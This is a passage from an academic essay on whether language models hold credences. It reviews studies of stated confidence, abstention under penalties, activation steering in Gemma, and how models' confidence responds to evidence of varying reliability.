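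Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend altering the state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that the model was using that representation.

Training on a proper scoring rule bears most directly on accuracy, provided the rule compared the state, or something that depended on it, with the facts. It bears less directly on coherence, because the usual loss scores each answer separately. It gives little reason to expect uniformity, because a network with separate mechanisms for cities and plants can score as well as one with a single mechanism.

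A proper scoring rule scores the probability a model outputs, whether or not anything uses that probability. An inner state can lower the penalty only if later parts of the network use it to produce the output. Training a model to write accurate percentages therefore favours an inner estimate that controls the percentage. It doesn't favour one that also controls when the model looks something up, so researchers have to test separately whether the estimate does this.

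### Bets, diagnoses and penalties

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, judging how likely something was in three and making a decision in the other 13.

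Many of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, offered a bet that won two points or lost one, or told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. In all three, acting only when the probability is above one third gives the best average result.

Smolin and Wilder fitted a single number to each case as the model's supposed degree of belief, and used the model's answers to some prompts to predict its answers to others. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predicting from just one stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the best models' predictability above chance. GPT-5.6 Terra acted at confidence levels close to the thresholds in its instructions, while weaker models often needed more confidence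 to act when the same choice was presented as a bet.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a model's beliefs, because nobody can pay a model and it may not care about money. That matters less here, since the model only has to follow the payoffs in its instructions. A more serious difficulty is that a number can predict both the model's reports and its decisions without representing anything that causes them. A patient's age might raise the stated probability and make the model more likely to order a test, even if no part of the network estimates the risk.

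In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for probabilities and decisions after each piece. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Stated probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. The facts of the case cannot explain this, because they were identical throughout, but the reasoning could have influenced the probabilities and the decisions separately.

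Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probability includes all the information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses have the disease more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that the 30 per cent leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks. On average, knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for a Llama model.

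They also tested whether the decisions changed in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. The tests require no assumption about a model's preferences, but passing them would show only that the model behaves like someone who holds the stated belief and acts on it fairly sensibly.

The match is much worse when a model has to decide whether to trust its own answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. This generalises the earlier marking scheme, where a penalty of three made 75 per cent the threshold. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

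$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91 per cent, and at 100 it is 99 per cent. The table gives four models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit stated confidence | Score from the model's decisions | Score if a program applied the threshold |
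|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The models almost never abstained, even when Wang and colleagues told them to use their confidence to decide. A simple program that used the models' stated confidence did much better. Wang and colleagues allow that stated confidence may poorly reflect the state that controls the decision. But the models answered about as often whether the penalty was 0.1 or 100. If a hidden confidence had been controlling these decisions sensibly, it would have had to be above 99 per cent on nearly every question.

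These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. GPT-5.6 Terra is newer than the models in the table, and its choices were about events rather than its own answers, with thresholds between 5 and 33 per cent. The failure to abstain is also consistent with Kalai and colleagues' account of tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Still, a person's credence in a proposition is available for almost any choice that depends on it, which was not true of these models' stated confidence.

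Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's actions match its confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models defended their confident answers with only moderate consistency, and that better calibration sometimes went with a worse match between confidence and behaviour.

### Changing the confidence signal

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four possible answers and recorded the probability of the answer it chose, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. When they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of them. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77 per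 cent, and each further 10 points of confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did.

For the intervention they used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Without the intervention, Gemma abstained on 28 per cent of these questions. The largest shift towards confidence reduced this to 7 per cent, and the largest shift away from it raised it to 66.5 per cent.

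So the researchers changed something that controls whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that this was its confidence in the answer. They chose the direction by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so it may represent a readiness to abstain. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstaining option to the real answers. But Gemma always wrote the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstaining is almost the same as making it abstain less. A stronger test would be to take the direction from questions with no option to abstain and check whether it also changes Gemma's bets and stated confidence.

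The researchers also told models to answer only if they were more than $T$ per cent sure and otherwise to ask an all-knowing adviser, and they varied $T$. A model with 80 per cent confidence that followed this rule exactly would switch to asking at a $T$ of 80. GPT-4o switched at about 46, so it often asked for help when it was confident enough to answer. The threshold and GPT-4o's earlier confidence affected its choice about equally strongly, which is roughly how a credence and the stakes should combine.

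Gemma hardly responded to the original wording of this instruction. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. The result shows that Gemma can combine its confidence with a threshold, but it is weak evidence of how often Gemma would do so in ordinary use.

A model's stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than those probabilities did. A state can therefore influence choices without being the most accurate one available. Kumaran argues that stated confidence is mostly commitment to an answer. If the same is true of the state that controls abstention, that state guides action as a credence does but is not a good measure of how likely the answer is to be true.

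### Good and bad evidence

A credence should also change with the evidence, and change more when the evidence is reliable. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows the results for science questions.

| Text given with the question | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
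|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Good evidence for the right answer | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Evidence against the right answer | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Text about something else | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| A guess or vague memory that is right | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Good evidence raised both models' confidence, as it should. Irrelevant text lowered it, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure because irrelevant evidence should not change a credence. But the irrelevant text also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 14 percentage points, about as much as it lowered the model's confidence. The lower confidence was therefore a reasonable forecast of the model's accuracy with that text in the prompt, even though it was a bad response to the evidence.

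The results for misleading evidence are harder to interpret because the confidence applies to whatever answer the model gives. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that animal cells get their energy from mitochondria. After reading a false text, it answers "chloroplasts" with 80 per cent confidence. The measured confidence has fallen by only 10 points, but if the model is coherent, its confidence in mitochondria has fallen to at most 20 per cent. To measure how a credence responds to evidence, researchers would have to ask about the same proposition before and after the model reads the text.

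Kim and colleagues also varied the reliability of texts that all contained the right answer. One version might cite an authoritative source and the other an anonymous post, or one might report a controlled experiment and the other a casual observation. Both models stated higher confidence after the more reliable version. When the text reached the right answer by a guess or vague memory, stated confidence did not change significantly, but token probabilities and the share of repeated answers that agreed both rose slightly, much as they did after good evidence. One would expect this if mentioning a word makes a model more likely to produce it, whatever the reason for the mention.

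Models seem to respond less well to evidence about themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2026) had models predict whether they would succeed at a task and decide whether to attempt it when failure was costly. All were overconfident, and several became more so during multi-step tasks. An earlier version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reports that most models became only slightly less overconfident after failing.

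### Use that nobody trained

Suppose a model's confidence controls when it asks for help, although no training rewarded it for asking at the right time. On a selected-effect theory, this use cannot at first give the confidence a function. Similarly, feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them, so the first glide does not explain why those animals had feathers. If later training kept the confidence signal because it led to well-timed requests for help, guiding those requests would become one of its functions.

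A new use might also derive its function from an older ability, as a new shade of a chameleon's skin derives its function from the animal's ability to match its surroundings. Developers train chat models to follow many kinds of instructions, so the ability to combine confidence with an instruction may have a function even if a particular instruction, such as "ask if you are less than 70 per cent sure", is new. Whether this applies to GPT-4o or Gemma depends on how their developers trained them, and the study of abstention does not establish where their thresholds came from.

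In some cases a new use of an estimate doesn't have to supply a standard of accuracy, because training has already supplied one. Suppose developers trained a model to state its confidence, using a Brier penalty, and this shaped an inner estimate of whether its answer is right. A user then tells the model to look up any answer it is less than 80 per cent sure of. If the estimate is 0.9 for answers that are right only half the time, the model will fail to look up many wrong answers. The instruction gives the estimate a new use, but the estimate is at fault by the standard it already had from training.

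If a credence must play a role in a wider psychology, controlling when the model looks things up could give the estimate the role it lacked, but only if the same estimate that training made accurate controls the lookups. A model could write well-calibrated percentages using one mechanism and decide when to search using another that responds to the length of the question. Researchers could test for this by training a model only on its stated confidence, finding the internal estimate behind the percentages, and checking whether altering it changes when the model searches.
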